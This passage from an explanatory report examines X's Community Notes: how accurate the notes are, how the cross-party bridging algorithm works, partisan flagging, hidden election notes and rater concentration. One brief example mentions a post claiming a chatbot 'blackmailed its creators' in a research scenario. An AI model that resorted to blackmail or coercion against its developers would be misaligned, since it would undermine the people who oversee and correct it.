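### What Birdwatch users did

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to rate the articles they were given, whereas users of Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, chose which tweets to check. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) took the notes these users had written up to September 2021 and looked for published fact-checks of the same claims. They found matches for 2,208 tweets.

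Fact-checkers had given a clear verdict on 1,793 of these. The majority of note writers agreed with the verdict in 1,492 cases, or 83%. That sounds impressive until we separate the tweets that fact-checkers believed from those they rejected:

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Users: misleading | Users: not misleading | Users: tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |

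Labelling every tweet misleading without reading it would have matched the fact-checkers' verdicts in 1,593 cases, or 89%. Overall agreement is high because people mostly write notes about tweets they object to, and fact-checkers had rejected most of the claims in this collection. High agreement is therefore very weak evidence of whether users could identify the true claims.

Users were not always wrong when they called the 170 credible tweets misleading, either. A tweet often contains more than one claim. One tweet said that Chicago police had released a video showing a gun in a 13-year-old's hand. The matched fact-check covered whether the boy was holding a gun, while the user's note covered what the city's mayor had said about it. Another tweet took a joke by President Biden seriously. The fact-check confirmed that Biden had said the words, and the user's note explained that he was joking.

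Most of the tweets repeated claims that professionals had already checked, so Birdwatch users could often have looked up an existing answer. The note clearly came before the fact-check in only 129 cases, although in those cases users were about ten times faster on average. Writing notes on already-checked claims is useful because false claims keep circulating long after someone has debunked them, but it is weaker evidence that users could judge a new claim by themselves.

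Birdwatch users also rated the sources in one another's notes, and some of these ratings look partisan. Saeed and colleagues compared the ratings with the scores NewsGuard's journalists give websites. Of 656 notes with enough data, 238 cited sites that NewsGuard rated highly but most Birdwatch raters called low quality. One note, on a tweet calling Joe Biden president "in name only", linked to the Associated Press and the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Twelve of its 14 raters said the sources were unreliable.

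### Journalists, scientists and fifty climate articles

Journalists and fact-checkers supplied the expert benchmark in all of these studies. They are experts in checking news, but not necessarily in its subject. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of expertise in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020). They chose climate change as the topic because scientists largely agree about it while the American public does not.

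The researchers selected 50 popular English-language articles from a range of outlets and political positions. They recruited 49 students, mainly from journalism and media schools, and 26 workers from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They also recruited three scientists with doctorates in climate-related fields and three journalists. The journalists each had at least seven years' professional experience, but none specialized in science. All 81 people read every article and rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

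| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 15 lay raters and the journalists | 0.87 |
| 15 lay raters and the scientists | 0.72 |
| The journalists and the scientists | 0.77 |
| 15 students and 15 Upwork workers | 0.90 |

The lay figures in the first two rows average the results for students and Upwork workers, which hardly differed. Studying journalism gave the students no advantage, and the Upwork workers' ratings were slightly closer to those of both groups of experts. Increasing the crowd from 15 to 25 people didn't bring its ratings closer to the scientists' ratings.

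The lay crowd's ratings were nearly as close to the scientists' as the journalists' were (0.72 against 0.77), so it would be unfair to conclude that only professionals can judge science news well. A platform that replaced the crowd with these three journalists would have matched the scientists' ratings only slightly better.

The experts' written reasons suggest why. The researchers sorted 147 explanations by the criteria the experts mentioned. Journalists most often cited the publication's reputation, and were more likely than scientists to mention presentation, such as a missing date or the choice of font. Scientists put more weight on evidence and accuracy, and sometimes drew on their own knowledge of the research.

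All three journalists gave a BBC News story 5 out of 5, and one said the BBC's name had added to its credibility. All three scientists gave it 3. They objected to misleading pictures and to the word "hothouse" in the headline, because it suggested runaway warming, which one of them said cannot happen on Earth. The scientists rated an article about an academic paper from the Daily Wire, a right-wing website, 1.67 points higher on average than the journalists did. One scientist called the article reasonable reporting on a flawed study, while a journalist marked it down because of other things the site had published.

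Most people can judge the BBC's reputation more easily than a claim about runaway warming. Bhuiyan and colleagues think this may be why the crowd sided with the journalists, though they didn't ask lay raters to explain their scores. If they are right, the crowd was partly rating outlets again, even though its task was to rate articles.

The type of article may also matter. Both lay groups were closer to the scientists on opinion pieces than on news reports, while their agreement with the journalists didn't show the same drop on news reports. But there were only eight opinion pieces, so this is at most weak evidence. Political views had a clearer effect: Republicans and independents were further from both sets of experts than Democrats were. That pattern may be specific to climate change, which divides the American parties.

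Lay raters also disagreed more among themselves about articles on which the scientists and the journalists disagreed. Among Upwork workers, the spread of ratings rose almost steadily as the gap between the experts widened. Among students, it rose at first but fell for the articles with the widest gap. A wide spread of lay ratings could therefore warn readers that experts might disagree, which an average score would not show.

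Three scientists are a very small sample. One of them, whose background was in social science and environmental studies, agreed with the rest of the panel less than the other two did, and replacing that scientist might have changed the result. The scientists also agreed with one another less than the journalists did, which makes their average harder to predict, but this probably explains only a little of the crowd's shortfall. Based on the agreement within each panel, ratings that exactly matched each profession's views would have correlated at roughly 0.95 with these scientists' ratings and 0.97 with these journalists' ratings.

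Some other evidence suggests that subject experts see things the public misses. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, by Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which Maddalena and colleagues had a crowd and a group of experts assess 20 documents about vaccines. The two groups agreed well but not completely, and the experts were more critical.

Soprano and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate 180 statements by American and Australian politicians on seven separate qualities, including correctness, precision and completeness. The workers' overall verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The seven ratings gave largely independent information (a statement can be correct but incomplete, for example), which suggests that a single score leaves out useful detail.

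### What averaging can and can't remove

A simple model shows why a larger crowd might get no closer to the scientists. Suppose that each article has a true quality and that this quality has a variance of 1 across articles. (Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is.) Each person's rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = quality + shared error + private error

Private error differs from one rater to the next, because one person is tired, another dislikes the headline, and a third has just read something similar. We assume it has a variance of 3, so a single rating contains more error than information. Shared error is a mistake the whole crowd makes about an article, such as trusting a misleading headline because it comes from the BBC. Its variance is *s*. We also assume that neither kind of error is related to quality.

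Averaging the ratings of *k* people divides the variance of the private error by *k*, but it leaves the shared error as it was. The average therefore has a variance of 1 + *s* + 3/*k*. Quality is the only thing that the average and the true quality have in common, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 1. To get the correlation, we divide this covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together:

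correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + *s* + 3/*k*)

Here are the results for a crowd with no shared error and for one whose shared error has a variance of 0.96:

| Number of raters | No shared error (*s* = 0) | Shared error (*s* = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a real crowd. In this example, enlarging the second crowd from 15 people to a million would raise the correlation by only about 0.03. Three people with no misconception in common would reach about the same correlation as the million.

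The figures for 15 raters resemble the correlations of 0.87 and 0.72 that Bhuiyan and colleagues found, but their two correlations came from comparing the same lay raters with different expert standards. Most of the crowd relies on an outlet's reputation, which is hardly an error if "quality" means what journalists mean by credibility, but is one if it means what scientists mean.

Comparing one crowd with another won't reveal an error they share, because a shared error makes crowds agree more. In the model, two separate crowds of 15 would correlate at 0.83 if they had no shared error and at 0.91 if they had the same shared error with a variance of 0.96. The students and Upwork workers correlated with each other at 0.90 while both stayed far from the scientists, as the model would predict.

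The same reasoning applies to experts. Resnick and colleagues found that ratings from two crowds of 18 people who had searched for evidence correlated at 0.94 with each other and at 0.74 with a journalist's ratings. Most of the gap was probably due to the journalist's individual error, because two journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.65. Even ratings that matched the journalists' consensus perfectly would correlate at only about √0.65, or 0.81, with one journalist's ratings. On general news, then, the crowd and the journalists seem to have had similar ideas of what was misleading. But if both groups trusted the same wrong story, their agreement would be counted as a success for the crowd. Bhuiyan and colleagues could measure how far the crowd was from scientific opinion only because they also asked scientists.

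### Vaccine notes on X

A 2024 study in *JAMA* seems to contradict the climate results. John Ayers and colleagues found 657 Community Notes about Covid-19 vaccination from the year after December 2022. They assessed a random sample of 205, and the reviewers included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97.5% of the sampled notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate.

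The note writers had an easier task than the climate raters because they could choose which posts to answer and look for a source before writing. A co-author of the study says in UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". About half dealt with supposed side effects of vaccines, and more than a third with conspiracy theories. Allen and Ayers, in *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, attribute the high accuracy partly to this focus on clear factual errors, such as the claim that vaccines contain 5G chips.

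The volunteers could also draw on work that experts had already done. The reviewers found that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and another 44% cited moderately credible ones, such as major news outlets and fact-checkers. So the study is good evidence that volunteers can find and accurately report settled expert knowledge. It doesn't show that they could work out an answer when experts haven't published one or still disagree, as they do on many questions about AI.

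This dependence on experts is one reason to doubt that crowds can replace them. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the major platforms' systems and concluded that community efforts are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers. If a platform stopped paying for fact-checks and fewer were published as a result, its note writers would have fewer to cite.

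The 97.5% figure also covers only notes that X had published, and most notes are never published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data up to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", which allows X to show them to everyone. Another 87.1% still needed more ratings, and contributors had rated the rest unhelpful.

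We can't infer the accuracy of hidden notes from the accuracy of published ones. Suppose X publishes 94 of 1,000 notes, and 92 of those 94 (about 98%) are accurate. Of the 906 hidden notes, 880 might be accurate, which would mean the system is withholding hundreds of good corrections, or only 200 might be, which would mean it is protecting readers from hundreds of bad ones. Experts would have to review a random sample of the hidden notes to find out which is closer to the truth.

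Even that would leave out misleading posts that nobody wrote a note for. Davey Smith, another co-author of the study, acknowledged to UC San Diego that notes address "only a fraction" of vaccine misinformation posts. Allen and Ayers also report a worry that misleading posts on controversial topics may go without a note because contributors with different politics can't agree on one. If that happens often, the notes X publishes could be almost all accurate and still be missing from the posts people argue about most.

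## How cross-party agreement rules resist partisan capture

X leaves many contested posts without notes because its bridging rule hides any note that only one side likes. The company adopted the rule in February 2022, when it was still called Twitter. In the previous year, contributors to Birdwatch had tended to judge posts and notes along party lines.

### Partisans checking their opponents

In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), Allen, Martel and Rand found that those early contributors mostly challenged posts by their political opponents rather than by their own side. Contributors' politics also strongly predicted which notes they rated helpful.

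Partisans can still be right about their opponents. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that Birdwatch contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases, according to MIT Sloan, where Rand worked at the time. Agreement from one fact-checker is a weak standard, but the result fits Martel's view that partisanship is "a good incentive for people to fact-check content", because people will work unpaid to find an opponent's mistakes.

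Letting the same partisans decide which corrections everyone sees is riskier. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that Birdwatch originally classed a note as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was. If 90% of a note's raters support one party, they can reach that threshold even if no opponent rates the note helpful.

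### Which party's posts get notes

If partisans mostly check their opponents, the party with more contributors might flag the other more often, regardless of which party is more accurate. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called posts misleading. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts with proposed notes and 70% of the posts with notes that X's algorithm rated helpful.

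Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading material, and that biased fact-checkers can't be the reason platforms sanction them more. They considered two other explanations. One was that Republicans post more on X, but Democrats had written more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts. The other was that Democrats outnumber Republicans among contributors. If that explained the imbalance, bridging should have reduced it, because a helpful note needs support from both sides. Instead, the imbalance grew, because X rated 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

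This is a good answer to the charge that Democratic raters simply outvoted Republican ones, but other explanations are possible. Bridging can only choose among notes that somebody wrote, so if Democrats write more notes, the ratio of 2.3 partly reflects how many Republican posts they checked. That doesn't explain the higher success rate as well, since people who search harder should turn up weaker cases. Republican contributors may also accept good notes about Republicans more readily than Democratic contributors accept good notes about Democrats, in which case Republican posts would collect more published notes even if both parties were equally careless.

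Deleted posts complicate the comparison further. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analyses the 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025. Among American posts that had proposed notes and were still online, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a helpful note, against 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. But a third of all posts with helpful notes had disappeared, compared with 15% of other posts with notes, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that left-leaning users may delete such posts more often. Assuming that other posts disappear equally often on both sides, deletion would explain the whole gap only if posts with helpful notes survived about 40% less often on the left than on the right. That would be a large difference, but it is consistent with these data.

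The party gap is good evidence that Republicans would still receive more corrections than Democrats without professional fact-checkers, but weaker evidence of how much more misleading Republicans' posts are.

### How bridging works

Bridging requires agreement between people who usually disagree. X's algorithm uses past ratings to work out who disagrees with whom, and it has no record of which party anyone supports.

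Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method while they were working at Twitter. They turn each rating into a number, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. (X now counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5.) The system then tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is how favourably contributors rate notes in general. The rater intercept measures a rater's leniency, since some people call nearly everything helpful. The rater factor and note factor are *viewpoint factors*, numbers that describe where each rater and each note stands in the system's main disagreement. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The *note intercept* is the part of a note's helpfulness that neither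 leniency nor viewpoint explains, and X uses it to decide whether to publish the note.

None of these values are known at first, so the computer starts with arbitrary ones, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and repeatedly adjusts the values to shrink the errors. Two people who keep agreeing end up with similar factors, and two who keep disagreeing end up with factors of opposite sign. In the United States, the factors closely follow party politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed them and found that 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor with one sign, while 95% of those on posts by Democratic members had a factor with the other.

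Suppose 80 left-wing raters with a factor of +1 and 20 right-wing raters with a factor of −1 each rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.5, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict.

Everyone on the left rates note A helpful and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful. Its plain average is 0.8. To predict these ratings, the system needs a note intercept and a note factor that satisfy two equations:

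left: 0.5 + intercept + factor = 1

right: 0.5 + intercept − factor = 0

Adding the equations gives 1 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Viewpoint therefore explains all of note A's support.

On both sides, 80% of raters call note B helpful and the rest call it unhelpful. Its plain average is also 0.8, but now both equations equal 0.8, so the factor must be 0 and the intercept 0.3. Bridging therefore separates two notes that a plain average would treat as equally good. The size of each camp doesn't affect the intercept. With 20 raters on the left and 80 on the right, note A's average would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but its intercept would still be 0.

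Things are less clear when only one side turns up. If the 20 right-wing raters never see note A, the right-hand equation disappears, and all we know is that the intercept and factor add up to 0.5. The system chooses between the possible pairs by adding a penalty for large values to the errors it tries to shrink:

penalty for a note = 0.15 × intercept² + 0.03 × factor²

The penalty on the intercept is five times as heavy as the penalty on the factor, so the system first attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint. The pair with the lowest total penalty is an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42. With equal penalties, both would have been 0.25. If the right-wing raters then also find the note helpful, the intercept rises to about 0.5. A note therefore needs support from people with different factors to score high, however enthusiastic one side is.

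In 2022, a note needed an intercept of 0.40 to be published. The system classed notes at −0.08 or below as unhelpful and left everything in between in "Needs More Ratings". Note B would therefore have stayed hidden despite its broad support. With our example's mean of 0.5, a note would need an average of 0.9 from both sides.

The system also calculates everything twice. After the first round, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes. In 2022 these filters removed about half of the raters. They keep careless people from influencing the results, but they can also remove people who often dissent for good reasons.

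X has since added more conditions. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that a note's viewpoint factor must now lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so note A would narrowly fail. X also runs extra models for particular topics and groups of users, but each still puts viewpoints on a single line.

### Does it reduce partisanship?

In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users notes selected by different rules. Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by other rules, such as the 84% rule, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. Republicans were still less likely to call the bridging notes somewhat or extremely helpful for understanding the issue. Close to half did, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

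Bertani and colleagues tested whether the change also affected contributors' behaviour by comparing 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before it and the seven months after. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. In the network of who rated whom favourably, a score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Yet the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors disagreed more often but less consistently along party lines.

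A banner told contributors that a majority would no longer decide a note's status, which may have encouraged them to look for wording that opponents could accept. Birdwatch was also gaining contributors at the time, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the two causes. But the shift appeared among people active in both periods, which makes new arrivals a less likely explanation.

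The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weak. Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance. Fewer notes also received a verdict under bridging than would have under the old rule, which Bertani and colleagues describe as trading coverage for broader agreement.

### What stays hidden

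Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured that trade-off on divisive subjects. For each of four elections, they compared notes about the election with all notes from the same country, from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes rated helpful | All notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
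| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the United States, election notes were less than half as likely to appear as notes in general, and in the three European countries they were about a quarter less likely. But X published 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which few people in either party defend. Among posts that had notes proposed, only 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign received a note rated helpful.

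The same problem probably arises outside the United States, because the system finds the main political divide elsewhere too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its viewpoint factors in 13 countries with separate estimates of people's politics, based on which members of parliament they followed. If two people received notes on opposite sides of the system's divide, we could use their estimated political positions to tell which person was on which side about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by guessing. Accuracy was highest in Poland and lowest in Israel.

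Many of the hidden election notes may have been bad, so to show that bridging suppresses accurate corrections, we need cases where the facts are clear.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim of election fraud that spread on X. On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed of votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary updated one group of candidates a minute before another group, which included Spencer Pratt, a conservative. A screenshot from that minute seemed to show a batch of 24,000 votes with none for Pratt, and people on X presented it as proof of fraud. Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than the incumbent mayor. County records showed the mistake, and a federal prosecutor appointed under President Trump publicly called the claim false.

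DiResta, who researches online rumours, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Those posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the rumour, citing sources such as the county's results page, but none of the 60 reached helpful status. Most had plenty of ratings, and a public dashboard listed nearly all of them as notes whose raters disagreed rather than notes with too few ratings.

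X's labels make such cases hard to spot. The R Street Institute explains that "Needs More Ratings" also covers notes that an automatic check has held back because their early ratings were sharply polarised. These notes can already have dozens of ratings, and for some of them, more ratings may never produce agreement.

The bridging formula does not depend on whether a note is true. If note A in our example had been one of the accurate notes about the Los Angeles count, its intercept would still have been 0. The rule that stops the 80 from imposing a false note on the 20 therefore also lets the 20 block a true one. DiResta argues that party-line disagreement can in this way become a veto on a basic fact-check.

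### A second line of disagreement

People can also disagree for reasons other than party. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues tried giving each rater and note a second viewpoint factor, but this reduced the error in predicting ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept a single factor, partly because they had little data, and expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew.

Andreou and Sirivianos repeated that test with far more data. They fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, using the public release of 14 June 2026, and gave each rater and note two factors instead of one. To find out whether the extra factor captured something real, they hid 2% of the ratings and measured how well the model predicted them. They ran the full comparison on a smaller release from July, because X had replaced the June file:

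| Viewpoint factors | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second factor improved the model about a quarter as much as the first, and the third hardly improved it. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, adding a second factor didn't help at all, so the improvement with the real ratings didn't come just from giving the model more numbers to adjust.

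The first factor seems to separate left from right. Raters divide strongly along it on immigration and elections, but not on scams. On the second factor, notes about Covid-19 vaccines and about Ukraine lie furthest from the middle, while notes about immigration lie near it. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret this factor as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had found a hint of this in Japan and Brazil, where X's single factor partly followed attitudes to elites as well as left and right.

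Notes that divide raters on this second axis are published much less often. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divided left and right least and kept those with at least 100 ratings. They sorted these into five groups by distance from the middle of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest the middle and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it. Without the 100-rating minimum, the share fell from 45.8% to 2.7%, partly because notes far from the middle of the second axis attract fewer ratings.

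To add such a note to the example, suppose half the raters on each side trust official institutions and half don't. Note C relies on a public health agency. Those who trust institutions rate it 1 and those who don't rate it 0, whatever their party. Note D is mediocre, and everyone rates it 0.5. The last three columns show the values a two-factor model would assign.

| Note | Who likes it | Plain average | Intercept | Party factor | Trust factor |
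|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | Most people on both sides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | People who trust institutions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | Everyone, slightly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left and the right each give note C an average of 0.5, so a model with only a party factor assigns it an intercept of 0 and a factor of 0. Note D gets the same numbers, so a one-factor model can't distinguish a note that half of each party finds very helpful from one that nobody cares about.

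A note about an AI incident could easily resemble note C. If it relies on the developer's account, people who trust the company may find it helpful and people who don't may reject it, whichever party they support.

But note C would stay hidden even if X added a second factor, because X publishes notes based on their intercepts and note C's is still 0 in the two-factor model. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same pattern in the real data: notes far out on the second axis had low intercepts whether the model had one factor or two. They say that X's current rule wouldn't publish these notes under a two-factor model either, and that some may simply be less helpful. The fall from 71.5% to 11.7% therefore doesn't show how many more good notes X would publish if it added a factor.

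They are also cautious about calling the axis trust in institutions, because they inferred the label from the topics and never measured anyone's trust. Some of the pattern may be regional or linguistic. X's grouping of users by region, country or language explains 7.1% of the differences between active raters on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the first.

One test supports the idea of a lasting second viewpoint without showing what it is. The researchers estimated each rater's two factors without the Covid-19 and Ukraine notes, and the second factor still helped predict how those people rated notes on those topics. But this second factor was no more closely related to the supposed trust axis than to the left-right one.

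A platform that added a trust factor would still have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both the party and trust divides or only one. Requiring both would hide even more notes. Requiring only one would let note C through, since both parties like it equally. It would also let through partisan notes like A, which bridging was supposed to keep out, because left-wing raters like note A whether or not they trust institutions.

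### Choosing a source that both sides accept

Note writers can influence the outcome by choosing their sources well. Solovev and Pröllochs examined this in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025). According to Andreou and Sirivianos's summary, the odds that people judge a note helpful are 2.33 times higher if it links to an outside source. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of favourable ratings rises by less than a factor of 2.33. If 40% of ratings were favourable for notes without a link, about 61% would be favourable for notes with one.

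Some of that difference may arise because people who add a link also write better notes. Since 96% of the notes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed contained a link, few writers can now gain an advantage just by adding one. Their choice of source probably matters more. Solovev and Pröllochs found that notes linking to highly biased sources did worse, whether the source leaned left or right.

Contributors often cite sources that appeal to their own side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a correlation of 0.74 between American contributors' viewpoint factors and the political bias of the news outlets they cited. Among American notes that cited professional fact-checks, X rated 21.3% helpful, well above average. The rate was 26.9% for right-leaning writers and 17.6% for left-leaning writers. Left-leaning contributors cite fact-checks more often, so a right-leaning writer who cites one may be offering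 evidence that the other side already trusts, but the study didn't test why these notes succeeded.

If both sides reward sources they respect, bridging gives writers a reason to look for better evidence. This only works when there is a source both sides respect, and there may not be one early in an AI incident.

### Silence as the price of legitimacy

Supporters of bridging can accept these gaps and still defend the rule. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss good notes rather than publish bad ones, because they thought showing poor notes to more people would endanger the community and its reputation. If X published note A, right-wing readers might conclude that the left controlled the system, and then distrust note B as well. On this view, X has to leave some divisive posts without notes so that people will believe the notes it does publish.

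Without a cross-party agreement rule, professional fact-checkers can be seen as partisan. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers favour one side. By contrast, de la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* reports an experiment that compared notes with simple warnings from experts. Trump supporters rated misleading posts that suited their own politics as 4.5 percentage points more misleading with a note than with a warning, and Biden supporters rated theirs as 2.4 points more misleading. People seem to accept criticism of their own side more readily from a note. But unlike simple warnings, notes explain what is wrong with a post, which may account for much of the difference. De la Fuente and colleagues also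 list explanatory context among the reasons people trust notes. If that is the main reason, experts could earn some of the same trust by explaining their verdicts, and they wouldn't need to stay silent when the parties disagree.

The defence also assumes that the trust earned by notes on easy subjects makes up for the lack of notes on hard ones. A reader who has seen dozens of good notes about scams may well trust the system, but that trust can't correct a false belief about an election if no note appears. DiResta supports Community Notes and calls it a genuine answer to the distrust of fact-checkers. But she complains that it may leave open whether a claim is true and settle only "whether people who disagree about it can agree on a note".

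The platform partly decides how many notes go unpublished, because it sets the threshold and the penalties, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out. If X lowered the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, it would publish note B and still keep note A hidden. X could therefore show more notes without letting one party decide, but only notes that both sides already liked fairly well. That change wouldn't have helped the accurate notes in Los Angeles if their ratings looked like note A's. A threshold low enough to publish those would also publish false notes that only one party liked.

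For claims like these, a platform needs another way to decide. DiResta favours using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd, as do Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The case for showing no note when the crowd can't agree is much stronger on a platform that does this, such as TikTok, because fact-checkers can still check those posts. It is weaker for Meta in the United States, where the company replaced its fact-checkers with notes.

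## Organised manipulation, a small core of raters and AI-written notes

A small fraction of the 1.4 million people in Community Notes do most of the rating. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% cast 61.5%. If 100 people cast 1,000 ratings in those proportions, one person would cast 231, the next nine about 43 each, and the other 90 about four each.

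X's algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so people who rate thousands of notes have the most influence over what it treats as the main disagreement between raters. Andreou and Sirivianos warn that these people's views may not be typical. The algorithm also has little information about occasional raters, so a note rated mostly by them may pass or fail partly by luck.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) looked at ratings of notes on posts by accounts with a known political label. The more active raters were, the more their ratings also clustered on particular authors, though some clustering would happen even if people picked notes at random.

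Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, the ones that readers see, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. New authors are also leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

People might give up because X publishes so few notes. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared authors whose first note scored just above the publication threshold with those whose first note fell just short, a difference that is largely luck. Publication raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. In May 2025 a fault briefly hid all notes from readers, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. Many contributors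 therefore seem to care whether readers see their notes, though many others kept contributing during the fault.

X's rules may also discourage dissent. New contributors need a certain score before they can write notes. Their score rises when they rate a note the way the system eventually classes it and falls when they don't. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that this could reward people for predicting the majority's verdict instead of giving their own. An AI researcher who rejects a popular but mistaken note about an incident would lose points.

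### Raters skip claims that are hard to check

Volunteers choose which notes to rate and have little reason to choose difficult ones. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether this affects which posts get corrected. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They then showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 Americans. Two people scored each post from 1 to 5 on how believable its claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check.

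Of the posts that people considered easiest to check, 9.3% had a published note, compared with 5.0% of the hardest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, reposts and the poster's number of followers. Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. Among posts that people found both hard to check and believable, only 4.6% had a published note.

Contributors wrote just as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated them. Each extra point of difficulty went with about 6.5 fewer ratings on the post's most popular note. Most of the missing ratings were favourable, and the number of unfavourable ratings hardly changed. These notes therefore failed for lack of ratings, whereas the Los Angeles election notes had plenty of ratings but divided the raters.

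The two people who judged each post barely agreed on how hard it was to check, so the difficulty scores are unreliable. But random disagreement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the real effect may be larger. Notes on hard claims contained slightly fewer links, so some may have deserved less support. The researchers also fact-checked the posts with OpenAI's models, which did not rate the harder ones as more likely to be true.

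"Laziness" is only one interpretation, because the study measured how many people rated each note, not why others didn't. Some contributors may have read a note and left it unrated because they knew they couldn't judge it, which would also leave the post without a correction.

This is a problem for notes about AI incidents. Suppose a post says that a chatbot "blackmailed its creators", and a note explains that researchers had written a scenario that gave the model few other options. To judge the note properly, a rater would have to find and understand the right passage in a long technical report. Wack and colleagues chose vaccines partly because people care enough about them to make an effort. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects that attract less interest, but nobody has yet tested this on AI news.

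### Small groups that work together

Raters could also agree in advance how to rate. Researchers can't easily tell which hidden notes on X deserved to appear, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They decided which notes were helpful, generated ratings that resembled the real distribution, and checked which notes X's algorithm would publish.

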